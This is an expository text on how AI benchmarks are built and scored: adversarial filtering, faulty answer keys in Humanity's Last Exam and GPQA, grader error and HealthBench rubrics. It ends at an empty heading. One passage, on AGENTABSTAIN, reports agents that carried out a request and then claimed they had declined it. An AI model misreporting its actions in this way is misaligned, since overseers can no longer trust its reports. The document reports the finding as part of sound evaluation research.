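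The team did this with 18 models on four datasets, then trained the models fully and tested each one on each filtered set. MNLI and SNLI test whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Cosmos QA and SocialIQA are multiple-choice tests of common sense.

Filtering made the tests harder for nearly every model, and stronger filter models generally made them even harder. On MNLI, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%, where guessing would give about 33%. Scores on Cosmos QA and SocialIQA fell less, and most models stayed well above chance, perhaps because the original scores were further below the maximum.

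The rankings changed with the filter model, and Phang and colleagues don't choose between two explanations. Filtering may distort comparisons, as it did for the rival in the example. Or the models' scores may have ended up so close together, between about 35% and 45% on MNLI and SNLI, that a few questions changed the order. Close scores would be a problem even with a perfectly fair filter. On the two common-sense tests, where scores stayed further apart, stronger models still tended to rank higher, although the exact order varied.

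There is firmer evidence that filtering is unfair to the filter model. When the researchers used each model to filter the test and then ranked that model on the remaining questions, almost every model fell in rank, usually by several places. Only the weakest models didn't, because they had little or no room to fall. No model rose, although some should have if noise alone had reordered them.

Filtering also tended to keep questions that people disagree about. Five crowdworkers had labelled each MNLI and SNLI test question, and a label counted if at least three agreed. The stronger the filter model, the lower the agreement on the questions that remained. The questions removed in the first round had high agreement throughout. Some of the remaining questions may be hard, but others may be ambiguous or have the wrong label, and the study could not separate these groups. A model that loses marks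 on an ambiguous or mislabelled question may have given a reasonable answer.

Phang and colleagues found similar signs in two datasets that people had written with a model in the loop. For ANLI, writers tried to fool BERT-Large in the first round and RoBERTa-Large in the next two. In the later rounds, most models scored no better than chance, but RoBERTa-Large scored clearly below it. Random guessing would score at chance, so the writers must have found questions that RoBERTa-Large reliably got wrong, and a second try would not have helped it much. The other dataset, AdversarialQA, showed a milder version of the same effect. Since only two of the models tested had been used to filter these datasets, this is much weaker evidence than the AFLite results.

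All 18 models were small by current standards, with at most 1.5 billion parameters, and the researchers trained each one for its task. The effects may differ in size for a modern chatbot, but their causes probably still apply, because any model tends to make certain kinds of mistakes and any large pool contains some bad questions.

### Sets that stop being hard

The questions in a filtered set were hard for particular models at a particular time. In *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?*, Sung, Gor and colleagues (2024) set out to measure how long such questions stay hard. They argue that skilled people should answer a good adversarial question correctly while skilled models fail. Their measure, AdvScore, needs answers from both people and models.

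They start with item response theory, a standard tool in educational testing. It estimates a skill for every person and model, and two properties for every question: its difficulty, and its discriminability, which is how sharply the chance of a correct answer rises with skill. The chance that someone answers correctly is

σ(discriminability × (skill − difficulty)),

where σ is a curve that runs from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 when skill matches difficulty. A good question sorts the able from the less able. With a hopelessly ambiguous one, such as "What is a capital of Georgia?", skill makes little difference.

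AdvScore combines three quantities for each question:

AdvScore = μ ÷ (1 + δ) × (1 + κ)

Here μ is a typical skilled person's chance of answering correctly minus a typical skilled model's. δ measures disagreement among the most skilled people and lowers the score of questions that may be badly posed. κ runs from 0 to 1 and raises the score of questions that separate strong from weak. If skilled people have a 70% chance and skilled models 50%, with δ at 0.1 and κ at 0.9, the score is 0.2 ÷ 1.1 × 1.9, or about 0.35. A negative score means the question is easier for models than for people. A dataset's score is the average of its questions' scores.

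The team that built AdvQA compared it with three other datasets designed to be difficult for models. AdvQA scored 0.31, and TrickMe, a set of quiz questions, scored 0.13. FM2, a fact-checking set, scored −0.07, and Bamboogle, whose questions require two linked facts, scored −0.21. The team also recalculated the scores year by year as new models appeared. TrickMe was the most adversarial set in 2020, but its score then fell sharply. FM2 and Bamboogle had been negative since 2022, so descriptions of them as difficult for models are out of date.

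As AdvQA's question writers worked, an interface showed them what several question-answering systems would reply and which words most influenced the reply, and they revised their questions accordingly. One question asks for the president of the country that the second letter of "BRICS" stands for. People answered Putin, while GPT-4 named the country, Russia, instead of its president. The writers produced 399 questions, and 182 remained after an editor and teams of trivia experts had removed the bad ones.

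AdvQA's first place is unsurprising, since Sung and colleagues designed both the set and the measure, and compared it with only three other sets. AdvScore would also be difficult to apply to Humanity's Last Exam, because it needs many people to answer the same questions, and few people have the specialist knowledge required, such as the anatomy of hummingbird bones. But the basic advice to retest a question set on new models, and to stop calling it adversarial once they do well, applies to any filtered bank.

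### Getting back to the original pool

In *Adversarial Benchmark Evaluation Rectified by Controlling for Difficulty*, Mehrbakhsh, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo show when the filtered set alone is enough to estimate how a model would do on the full pool. They use the term "adversarial benchmark contamination" for the bias that arises when organisers choose new test material because earlier systems failed on it. The new test then depends on the old systems' weaknesses, so its average score no longer describes the original problem.

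The proposed solution is to sort the questions by difficulty, measure accuracy at each level, and average the results, weighting each level by its share of the original pool. In the example with 1,000 questions, the filter model's second-try accuracy on the kept set is 95%, 50% and 5% at the three levels. Weighting these by 60%, 30% and 10% gives 72.5%, the model's true accuracy on the pool.

The method was tested on image classifiers. One network, trained on a mixture with extra difficult pictures, scored 69.1% on a test with the same mixture. The method predicted that the network would score 76.4% on the original pictures, and it scored 76.7%.

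The estimate works only if the questions kept at each difficulty level are typical of that level. In a test that also changed the mix of picture types among the hardest examples, one estimate was 78.8% when the true figure was 75.0%. The difficulty levels should also come from a range of models that predate the filter. Even then, the estimate can be unreliable because it may depend heavily on a few questions. In the example, the 30 easy questions that survived the filter determine 60% of the result.

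When people write questions with a model in the loop, the score usually can't be converted into an accuracy on unfiltered questions. A writer who has spent an hour finding what confuses one model has not drawn a question from any pool, so there is no original mix of questions to restore. The same applies to much of Humanity's Last Exam, so its score can't be turned into an accuracy on "expert questions in general".

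### How to filter with less distortion

Asking the filter model each question several times, and keeping only those it fails every time, removes most of the questions it got wrong only by chance. These are the results for the pool of 1,000 questions.

| Failures required | Questions kept | Filter model's score on the next try | Score of a rival with unrelated errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 275 | 39% | 72.5% |
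| 2 | 167 | 26% | 72.5% |
| 3 | 123 | 19% | 72.5% |
| 5 | 87 | 10% | 72.5% |

Repeated attempts make the set reflect more accurately what the filter model can't do, but they also make comparisons less fair. The filter model trails an equally good rival by 33 points with one attempt and by more than 60 with five. Repeated attempts also eliminate more questions, so an organiser needs a larger pool to start with.

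Using several filter models spreads the disadvantage among them. If the organiser adds the rival as a second filter model and keeps only the questions that both get wrong on a first attempt, about 76 questions remain, and each of the two models scores 39% on them. An equally good third model with unrelated errors would still score 72.5%. The fairest options are therefore to filter with every model in the comparison or with none. Older models that nobody plans to rank are a reasonable choice, though their successors may share some of their weaknesses. Phang and colleagues also suggest combining varied filter models, and advise against judging a set's difficulty by the scores of the model that filtered it. They note that extra filter models would not stop disputed questions from accumulating in the set. To prevent that, organisers need more experts to check the remaining questions.

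Filtering can also distort a blueprint's mix of subjects. In the 200-question plan for structural engineers, a quarter of the questions (50) were on building codes. If the filter model fails 30 of those but only 37 of the other 150, building codes make up 45% of the remaining questions. The organiser should restore each subject to its planned share, even if that means writing many more questions on beams.

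The most useful safeguard is an unfiltered control sample. Before running the filter, the organiser sets aside perhaps 200 questions at random, gives them the same expert checks, and keeps them whether or not the models answer them correctly. In the example, the filter model and the rival would both score about 72.5% on this sample, which would show that the 33-point gap on the filtered set is not evidence of which is better overall. If writers work with a model that replies to their drafts, the organiser can save each writer's first draft from before the model replied. The control sample takes expert time on questions that models can already answer, which filtering was supposed to avoid, but 200 questions is a small number compared with thousands.

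Humanity's Last Exam has a private set of questions, which can help to detect models that have memorised the public ones. But a private set that went through the same filter can't show how models would do on unfiltered questions.

Finally, organisers should publish the details of the filter: which model versions they used and when, how many attempts each model had, the rule for passing, the grader, and how many questions they discarded in each subject. Phan and colleagues disclose most of this, and their list of filter models made the comparison of launch scores above possible. They also announced HLE-Rolling, a version they will update with new questions. Each update to such a bank needs a new disclosure, because scores on questions chosen against 2024 models can't be compared with scores on those chosen against later models.

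## Checking the answer key

Suppose the structural engineer had stored 45 kilonewton-metres as the answer for the beam built into walls. A model that answers 30 is right, but the grader marks it wrong. Every model that answers correctly loses one mark. If the bank is filtered, the mistake also makes the question more likely to be included, because the filter counts the right answer as a failure.

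### How filtering concentrates wrong keys

If a pool of 1,000 questions includes 30 (3%) with wrong keys, a filter that keeps 27.5% of the 970 sound questions leaves about 267 of them. All 30 faulty questions also pass the filter, so they now make up 10% of the bank. A stricter filter that keeps only 5% of the sound questions leaves about 49 of them and the same 30 faulty ones, which raises the faulty share to 38%.

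If a share *e* of the pool has wrong keys and the filter keeps a share *k* of the sound questions, the faulty share of the bank is e ÷ (e + (1 − e) × k).

| Wrong keys in the pool | Filter keeps 27.5% of sound questions | Keeps 5% | Keeps 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 17% | 50% |
| 3% | 10% | 38% | 76% |
| 5% | 16% | 51% | 84% |

This gets worse as the filter models improve, because they get fewer sound questions wrong. The table slightly overstates the problem because a model sometimes makes the same mistake as the question's writer. It then matches the wrong key, and the filter throws the question out.

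For Humanity's Last Exam, the models' answers failed to match the key in about 13,000 of 70,000 submission attempts. If 3% of the attempts had a wrong key and the models matched none of those keys, those attempts would make up 16% of the 13,000. The true figure could be quite different, since many attempts were probably revisions of one another, and expert reviewers later removed some of the bad ones.

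*From Small to Large* (2026) provides direct evidence that questions no model can answer are often faulty. Twelve models took a set of medical questions, and all twelve answered 107 of them incorrectly. On 94 of those, at least eight models gave the same wrong answer. Claude Opus 5.5 then audited each answer key without seeing the models' answers, and a second reviewer tried to defend any key it criticised. The criticism stood for 59 of the 94. Both reviews relied on AI, which may share the twelve models' mistakes, so clinicians still need to check the flagged questions.

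### The dispute over Humanity's Last Exam

In 2025 FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search scientific literature, examined the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers* (2025) quotes its finding that published, peer-reviewed evidence directly contradicted 29% (±3.7 points) of the answers. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, FutureHouse combined human review with AI analysis.

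The keyed answer to one question is that oganesson was the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, as a share of all terrestrial matter. FutureHouse objected that laboratories have made only five atoms of it, that it would probably be a solid, and that published tables of the Earth's noble gases leave it out. The keyed answer to another question is that a pharmacist must use a single-dose ampoule within an hour of opening it in a sterile environment. FutureHouse and an independent expert read the American standard as allowing an hour only for vials and requiring ampoules to be used immediately.

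FutureHouse blamed the incentives. Question writers had to submit questions that the models got wrong, but reviewers did not have to verify a solution if doing so would take more than five minutes. The reviewers' instructions gave an estimate of three to five minutes for a whole review, which is very little time for a question that needs graduate training.

According to *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, the organisers ran two audits of their own before release, each covering 200 questions (an earlier version of the paper says 300). Students from leading American universities solved the questions in full, then discussed each suspected error with the organisers and original writers until they all agreed. After the first audit, the organisers removed or revised questions similar to the bad ones. The final estimate of expert disagreement was 15.4%.

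In response to FutureHouse, Phan and colleagues had experts review a subset of biology, chemistry and health questions. Disagreement there was about 18%, or 25% if a single dissenting expert was enough to flag a question. They gave three reasons for not counting every dissent:

- One reviewer sometimes knew of a decades-old paper or a basic concept that the others had missed.
- Some answers came from the contributors' own experiments, so a literature search might not confirm them.
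- Some multiple-choice questions asked for the most plausible option, while outside reviewers looked for an answer that would stand without the options.

The organisers' single-dissenter figure of 25% is close to FutureHouse's estimate, falling just below its margin of 25.3% to 32.7%. The larger gap, between 25% and 18%, comes mostly from how the organisers settled objections. Discussion can rescue a good question, but it also gives a say to the question's writer, who stood to lose co-authorship and possibly a prize. Nobody else can use an unpublished result to confirm the answer key, even if the result is true. The "most plausible option" is also hard to reconcile with the exam's instruction that each question have "an objectively correct, univocal answer".

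None of these figures is exactly the share of wrong answers in the key, since published papers and dissenting experts can be wrong too. But even 15.4% would put about 385 of the exam's 2,500 answers in dispute.

### HLE-Verified and the risk of repairing with models

For *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked all 2,500 questions. Most of the team worked at Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models. Outside experts judged each question, answer and reference solution separately, and several strong models attempted each question eight times. The team's own experts then made the decision, and they confirmed 668 questions without changes.

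For questions that looked fixable, two expert teams independently proposed repairs, models generated others, and the internal experts chose the final version. This produced 1,143 repaired questions, though many of the repairs changed only the reference solution, which graders don't use. The remaining 689 questions are labelled uncertain, often because the field has no clear standard of proof, but they are not necessarily wrong.

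The team tested models on the text-only questions and averaged their scores over five attempts. In this table, "changed" questions have a new wording or a new key.

| Model | All, original | All, repaired | Changed, original | Changed, repaired | Unchanged (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40% | 48% | 19% | 49% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39% | 47% | 20% | 50% | 46% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33% | 43% | 14% | 52% | 40% |
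| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30% | 39% | 14% | 48% | 36% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25% | 36% | 8% | 47% | 31% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 20% | 29% | 8% | 43% | 24% |

Zhai and colleagues summarise the gains as 7 to 10 points overall and 30 to 40 points on questions whose text or key was wrong. For most models, the overall gain is about 26% of the gain on changed questions, which implies that about 26% of the text-only questions changed. The estimates in the last column are based on this share.

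GPT-5.2's calibration error on the changed questions also fell, from 63 to 28, because the original key had often marked its confident, correct answers as wrong.

In the last two columns, Grok scores 43% on the repaired questions but only about 24% on the unchanged ones, and GPT-5.2 scores 52% and about 40%. Oddly, the repaired questions are easier, especially for the weaker models.

Filtering may explain this. A question with a correct key got into the exam only if it was too hard for up to six models, but a question with a wrong key could get in without being hard. Once someone corrects the key, that question turns out to be of fairly ordinary difficulty.

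The other possibility is that the repairs were biased towards the models' answers. The prompt for the repairing model included earlier models' responses, and another model then picked among the candidate repairs. If models share a plausible mistake and it becomes the new key, they all gain marks, and the models most like those used in the repair gain most. The choice of questions to review can also inflate scores. Reviewers who concentrate on questions that models fail will rarely find a wrong answer in the key that the models also gave, so most corrections raise scores.

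Zhai and colleagues say that experts made the final decisions and never treated agreement among models as proof. Still, some repairs are debatable. In speculative decoding, a draft model proposes text and a second model accepts or rejects each piece. One question was what fraction the second model accepts when the same model does both jobs. The old key was "less than 1", because of small numerical differences between computations on a graphics chip. The new key is exactly 1. Theory supports the new key, but an engineer who has watched such a system run might defend the old one.

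The scores alone cannot show how much each explanation contributes. To find out, new experts could solve a sample of the changed questions without seeing the old key, the new key or any model's answer. If they agree with the new keys about as often as they agree with the keys of unchanged questions, model-guided repair probably did little harm.

### Does expert agreement put a ceiling on scores?

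Expert agreement on the full GPQA collection was at most 74%, so up to 26% of the questions could be faulty. If 26% were faulty, a model that knew all the science would score about 74%, and a higher score would mostly reflect skill at predicting the question writers' mistakes. Scores below 74% would still be informative, so even a question set with many errors could be useful for comparing weaker models.

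Models have since scored far above 74%, though on GPQA Diamond, the subset that experts had largely agreed on. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 95.45% on the Vals AI leaderboard, missing about 9 of the 198 questions. If 26% of the answers in the key, or about 51, were wrong, the model must have given at least 42 of those same wrong answers. Random guessing among four options would match about 13 of them, and a model that knew the right answers would match none. So the ceiling for Diamond must be well above 74%, unless models have memorised the published key.

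According to LabIndex, a site that tracks benchmarks, Epoch AI estimates that 5–10% of Diamond questions are invalid, which would put the ceiling at about 95%. A model could still score higher, because a flawed question can have a predictable answer. In the GPQA question with the misworded Kraus operators, an expert could rule out the other options and arrive at the one in the answer key.

The ceiling that faulty questions put on scores may already matter for Humanity's Last Exam. If 26% of the text-only questions were faulty, a model that got every sound question right but matched no faulty keys would score 74%. Claude Fable 5.2 scores 74.3%. It may still have missed some sound questions, because some changes only fixed notation, and the models in the table matched the original key on 8–20% of the changed questions. The organisers' figure of 15.4% faulty questions would put the ceiling nearer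 85%. Even so, the next few points gained on the original exam will be harder to interpret than the most recent ones.

Known errors in an answer key are a poor guide to the highest score a chatbot can achieve. FrontierMath is Epoch AI's set of very difficult mathematics problems. When Epoch AI wrote *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, it knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems and assumed an error rate of 10% to be cautious. A later audit corrected errors in 42%, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*.

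### Finding the bad questions

The most reliable check is blind re-solving, in which another expert works out the answer without seeing the key. Someone who reads the key first tends to look for reasons why it is right. The expert also needs enough time to solve the problem, and five minutes is too short for most graduate-level questions. A tester who cannot have the whole bank re-solved can start with a random sample. With a sample of 200 questions, an estimated error rate of about 15% has a margin of error of roughly five points either way.

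Panels of experts catch more errors, but they also raise more false alarms. Suppose each expert wrongly objects to 10% of sound questions, independently of the others. With three experts, requiring only one objection would flag 27% of the sound questions, while requiring two would flag about 3%. A sensible compromise is to investigate after one objection and leave the decision to an expert who neither wrote the question nor raised the objection. The question's writer should explain the answer but not take part in the decision.

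Models' answers can help identify which questions experts should check first. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) rechecked every multiple-choice statistics question that at most one model had answered correctly. It found two wrong keys among the 25 multiple-choice questions in a high-school exam, and none in two other exams.

Item statistics can help find errors in the answer key. On a sound question, stronger models should do better than weaker ones. If the key is wrong, this pattern may reverse, because the best models give the correct answer and are marked wrong, while some weaker models give the answer in the key. The simplest measure is the item-total correlation, which is the correlation between models' success on one question and their total scores. A negative value is a reason to check the key for that question.

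Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, prove that if a total score captures everything relevant about a model's ability, no two questions should be negatively correlated. Their method has four steps:

1. Record whether each model got each question right.
2. Estimate how strongly success on each question goes with success on every other question.
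3. Average these correlations for each question and rank the questions from lowest to highest.
4. Give the 50 most suspicious to experts.

The team did this for nine benchmarks. On the benchmark with the best result, experts confirmed faults in 42 of the 50 flagged questions (84%). The researchers counted ambiguous wording and grading faults as well as wrong answer keys. In GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the grader accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00". One Thai exam question had no correct option because the scanning software had misread a seven as a three.

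Truong and colleagues recommend using 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations, because similar models add little information. A sound question can also have a low correlation, and so look faulty, if it tests a specialty in which some otherwise weak models are strong.

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, fit two curves to each question's results from 114 models, one on the assumption that an extremely able model would always match the answer key and the other on the assumption that it never would. They flag a question if the second curve fits better. GPT-5.4 judged that the key was wrong for 95% of the 200 most suspicious questions, using several models' opinions but no human experts. Many of the errors came from older datasets whose answers benchmark builders had copied without checking.

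These statistics work only when models' results differ. Land and Bikel had to drop 1,685 of their 20,986 questions because every chatbot gave the same answer. Wrong keys are most concentrated in newly filtered banks, but nearly every model fails nearly every question there, so there is little to analyse. The tester has to rely on blind re-solving until better models arrive.

Precision also doesn't measure how many faults a method misses. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) compared its statistical flags with expert reviews of 373 MMLU questions. Depending on the signal, the flags caught only two to four of the nine known faults. *Jais 3* (2026) describes an audit of Arabic benchmarks that removed 5.3% of 69,168 questions. The audit examined only questions that at least one strong model had missed, so it could not find a wrong key that every model matched. Any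 audit that uses models should therefore also check a random sample of the questions where every model matches the key.

### Correcting the key without losing the old scores

If a question bank's maintainers correct its answer key without announcing the change, scores from before and after the correction can't be compared. Suppose an old model scored 60% on version 1 of a bank, and a new model scores 70% on version 2, which has 80 corrected answers. If the old model would score 66% on version 2, the real gain is 4 percentage points, not 10.

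The tester should therefore give each corrected release a version number, keep the old release available, and publish every change with a reason. Every reported score should include the version number. Terminal-Bench, a test of AI agents, became version 2.1 after revisions to 28 of its 89 tasks. A corrected set can also get a new name, as with HLE-Verified and SimpleQA Verified, which is a corrected selection of questions from SimpleQA.

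A tester who has kept the models' replies can mark them again with a new key, but needs to rerun the models on any question whose wording has changed. Epoch AI ran a selection of older models on the corrected FrontierMath so that readers could compare them with newer ones. If an old model is no longer available, the tester can compare it with new models only on the unchanged questions. That comparison is fair, but those questions may be harder than the rest, as they seem to be in Humanity's Last Exam, so the result should not be treated as a score for the whole bank.

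The tester also has to choose between repairing and removing a bad question. Removal is safer when nobody can establish the right answer, but it can change the test's planned mix of questions. Dropping all 689 uncertain questions from Humanity's Last Exam would cut heavily into the humanities and engineering, where the reviewers had most trouble settling the answer. If a question lacks the information needed to answer it, the tester can instead record "not available" as the correct answer, as *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) suggests for some medical calculations.

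Correcting the answer key usually changes models' scores more than their ranking. In *From Small to Large*, removing 125 flagged questions raised all twelve models' scores by two to three points, and the only change in ranking was to separate two models that had been tied. The six models in the HLE-Verified table also kept their order. But when most models already score near the maximum, a few bad keys can decide the ranking. Truong and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1 rose from third-lowest to second on GSM8K after a revision in which about 5% of the questions were found invalid.

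Very small errors can wait for the next scheduled release. *MisleadQA* (2026) audited a sample of 150 questions, found a problem in one, and reported it but left the question bank and the recorded replies unchanged. Releasing small corrections together, perhaps once a year, saves everyone from rescoring their models after every reported mistake.

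## Marking answers and giving partial credit

A grader can mark a reply wrongly even with a perfect answer key. Each marking method leads to its own kind of mistake, and a tester can find out how often these mistakes occur by having experts mark a sample of the same replies.

### Option letters, strings and numbers

Multiple-choice replies are the easiest to mark because a program can find the letter in the reply and compare it with the key. This fails when a model writes "A looks tempting, but C is right" and the program picks up the A, or when the model copies out an option without its letter. The tester can catch most of these errors by reading every reply in which the program found no letter or more than one.

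No marking method can show whether a model that picked the right letter knew the answer. A model that knows 60 answers out of 100 and guesses among four options on the rest scores 70 on average. If it can also rule out two wrong options each time, it scores 80. Without the options, the same model scores 60. The usual correction for blind guessing lowers the 70 to 60 but the 80 only to about 73, so a model that is good at elimination keeps an advantage. To measure how much the options help, a tester can give each model the same questions with and without them and report both scores. Questions such as "Which of the following is a fixed support?" have to be left out of that comparison because they can't be answered without the options.

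A program that requires free answers to match the key exactly almost never accepts a wrong reply, but it rejects many correct ones, as with the beam question, and is unfair to models that answer in full sentences. Testers often relax the rule and accept any reply that contains the key, but this accepts "It isn't 30, it's 45" when the key is 30. Nearly all the errors under the strict rule are among the rejected replies, so an expert should read a sample of those, and also a sample of the accepted replies if the relaxed rule is used.

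When the answer is a number, the tester can accept any reply within a set distance of the key. One question in AA-Omniscience asks for the heating value of coal coke, and the key is 24.8 million Btu per short ton. A reply of 25 is 0.8% too high, so it passes with a 1% tolerance but not with a 0.5% one. Jackson and colleagues class this reply as partly correct. On a question about a year, a 1% tolerance around 2000 would accept anything from 1980 to 2020. Each question therefore needs its own tolerance, and it should state the unit. An expert can check the tolerance by looking at replies that fall just inside and just outside it.

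### Language models and people as graders

A language model grader that accepts differently worded answers may also accept a vague reply that merely sounds right. The newest or largest model isn't necessarily the best grader. Jackson and colleagues compared four candidate graders with human marking and chose Gemini 2.5 Flash over GPT-5.

*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an unusually thorough check of an automated marker. The benchmark tests whether agents, which are models that can use tools such as email and payment systems, decline to act when they should. GPT-5.4 classifies each agent's final message as a refusal or not. In the main check, its classification differed from the majority verdict of three human markers on 4 of 200 messages, all of which it had wrongly counted as refusals by the human standard.

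Liu and colleagues also tried other graders. On 277 messages that people had marked, GPT-5.4 agreed with the human majority 97.1% of the time, GLM-5 94.2% and Claude Haiku 4.5 87.7%. A majority vote of the three agreed 94.6% of the time, which was worse than GPT-5.4 alone. GPT-5.4 didn't appear to favour GPT-5.5, also an OpenAI model, which scored 52.6% when graded by GPT-5.4, 51.2% by Haiku and 55.2% by GLM-5. The grading instructions had changed several times by then. At first the grader missed cases in which an agent refused the risky step and completed the safe ones.

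A grader that reads only the agent's final message can be misled about what the agent did. In 115 runs, the agent carried out the request and then reported that it had declined. Liu and colleagues also had a program check the record of the agent's actions, which caught 98 of these runs.

Human experts make mistakes too, and some are stricter than others. *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026) cites an evaluation programme in which two reviewers who scored the same batches differed by 0.79 standard deviations. If one of them had marked all of model A's replies and the other all of model B's, the difference between the reviewers would have looked like a difference between the models. Each expert should therefore mark replies from every model, without knowing which model wrote them.

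### How grader errors change a score

Suppose a grader, when checked against expert marks, rejects 6% of correct replies and accepts 2% of wrong ones. A model that answers half the questions correctly would then get a reported accuracy of 0.94 × 50% + 0.02 × 50%, or 48%.

| True accuracy | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|
| 20% | 20.4% |
| 50% | 48.0% |
| 90% | 84.8% |

The tester can correct the reported accuracy for the grader's errors. If the grader rejects a share *r* of correct replies and accepts a share *a* of wrong ones, then true accuracy = (reported accuracy − *a*) ÷ (1 − *r* − *a*).

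When the two error rates are the same for all models, grading errors narrow the gaps between the models' scores but don't change their ranking, whereas error rates that differ between models can change it. *EvidenceAgentBench* cites WellnessBench, where changing the grader moved the pass rates of three out of four models by 9 to 22 percentage points. The expert-marked sample should therefore include replies from every model compared, and the tester should calculate the error rates for each model separately.

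A grader's rate of agreement with experts can be misleading. If experts judge 90 of 100 replies correct, a grader that marks every reply correct agrees with them 90% of the time. Many testers use macro-F1 instead. For each verdict, F1 is twice the number of times the grader and the expert both gave it, divided by the number of times the grader gave it plus the number of times the expert gave it. Macro-F1 is the average over the two verdicts, and a perfect grader gets 1. The grader that marks every reply correct has an F1 of 180 ÷ 190, or 0.95, for "correct" and 0 for "wrong", so its macro-F1 is only 0.47.

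### Partial credit can reverse a ranking

Strict marking gives a reply full marks or nothing. Half marks for partly correct replies can change which model comes first.

| | Correct | Partly correct | Wrong | Strict marking | With half marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50 | 20 | 30 | 50 | 60 |
| Model B | 55 | 4 | 41 | 55 | 57 |

Model B leads by five points under strict marking, but model A leads by three when partly correct answers get the conventional half mark. The two tie when a partly correct answer earns 5/16 of a mark, or about 0.31, and A leads at any higher value. The winner therefore depends on how much a partly correct answer is worth to the person who reads it.

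Giving each sub-question its own mark is less arbitrary. On the beam question, "30 kN·m" with no location earns one mark out of two. This works well when the parts are independent, but otherwise a model can lose several marks for one mistake. For example, a model that misreads the supports gets both the moment and its location wrong.

A rubric can also weight its criteria differently and take marks away for things that a good answer should not contain.

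### HealthBench: scoring with physicians' criteria

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025, is the best-known test of this kind. OpenAI built it with 262 physicians who practise in 60 countries, according to HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025). It contains 5,000 realistic health conversations, and physicians wrote a rubric for each. The model under test writes the next reply in the conversation.

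The rubrics contain 48,562 criteria, or nearly ten per conversation. They cover accuracy, completeness, communication, attention to context and instruction-following. Physicians wrote most of the criteria for one specific conversation each, but 34 "consensus" criteria, such as one on emergency referrals, apply to many conversations. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used 3,474 of the rubrics to mark Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results. About 30% of the criteria in those rubrics described something the answer should avoid.

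Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, but never 0. GPT-4.1 reads the reply and decides whether it meets each criterion. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) sets out the calculation:

score for one conversation = points for all criteria met ÷ total of the positive points available

For example, suppose someone writes that their father is slurring his words and can't lift one arm. An invented rubric might look like this:

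| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Says to call emergency services now | +10 |
| Says to note when the symptoms began | +5 |
| Says not to give him food or drink | +3 |
| Uses plain language | +2 |
| Suggests waiting to see if it passes | −8 |

The positive points add up to 20. A plain reply that only says to call emergency services earns 12 points, or 60%. If it adds that the family could wait an hour first, its score drops to 4 points, or 20%. A plain reply that only suggests waiting gets −6 points, or −30%. The overall score is the average over all conversations, and any average below zero becomes zero.

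### How well GPT-4.1 agrees with physicians

OpenAI checked its grader, GPT-4.1, on 29,511 cases in which physicians had judged whether a reply met one of the 34 consensus criteria, and its macro-F1 was 0.709. *Does the Citation Matter?* repeated the check on 3,000 of these cases and got 0.707. *MeditronFO* (2026) scored each physician against the others who had judged the same reply and got 0.672. GPT-4.1 therefore agrees with physicians about as well as they agree with one another. This result reflects the criteria as much as the grader, since 0.67 is far from perfect agreement and many of the physicians' own marks are open to dispute.

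The check also covers only the consensus criteria, while most criteria in a typical rubric are specific to one conversation. *MeditronFO* used a different grader, Gemma-4-31B, which scored 0.698 on the consensus criteria, almost the same as GPT-4.1. But Gemma was more lenient than GPT-4.1 on the conversation-specific criteria. The difference varied with the type of criterion, so subtracting a constant could not remove it, and *MeditronFO* therefore does not compare its scores with published ones.

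*ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical test, has a better design. Two separate groups of physicians marked the same replies against the rubrics for 250 cases, making 82,500 decisions per group. The grader's macro-F1 was 0.844 against one group and 0.808 against the other. These figures come from a different test, so they don't show that its grader is better than GPT-4.1.

### The full set and the Hard subset

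HealthBench Hard contains the 1,000 conversations, out of 5,000, that models handled badly. The rubrics and the grader stay the same, so any difference between a model's scores on the two sets comes from the choice of conversations. The first five rows of this table are scores OpenAI published in 2025, and the last two come from its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

| Model | Full set | Hard subset | Difference |
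|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.0% | 0.0% | 32.0 |
| o3-mini | 37.8% | 4.0% | 33.8 |
| o1 | 41.8% | 7.9% | 33.9 |
| o4-mini | 50.1% | 17.5% | 32.6 |
| o3 | 59.8% | 31.6% | 28.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.6% | 31.1% | 24.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 56.9% | 34.2% | 22.7 |

Every model scores more than 20 points lower on the hard conversations than on the full set. GPT-4o earned about a third of the available points on the full set but scored 0.0% on the hard conversations, and someone who saw only the second score might think its medical answers were worthless. The scoring rule also turns negative averages into zero, so GPT-4o's actual average on the hard conversations may have been below zero.

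The five 2025 models rank in the same order in both columns, so here the selection changed their scores but not which model looked best.

GPT-6 Astra scores lower on the full HealthBench set than o3 did in 2025. OpenAI believes that HealthBench is approaching a noise ceiling, where the remaining lost marks mostly reflect disputable criteria and grading errors. This is plausible, since agreement between physicians is only 0.67. But the newer models also write shorter answers, which lowers their HealthBench scores.

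### How long answers collect marks

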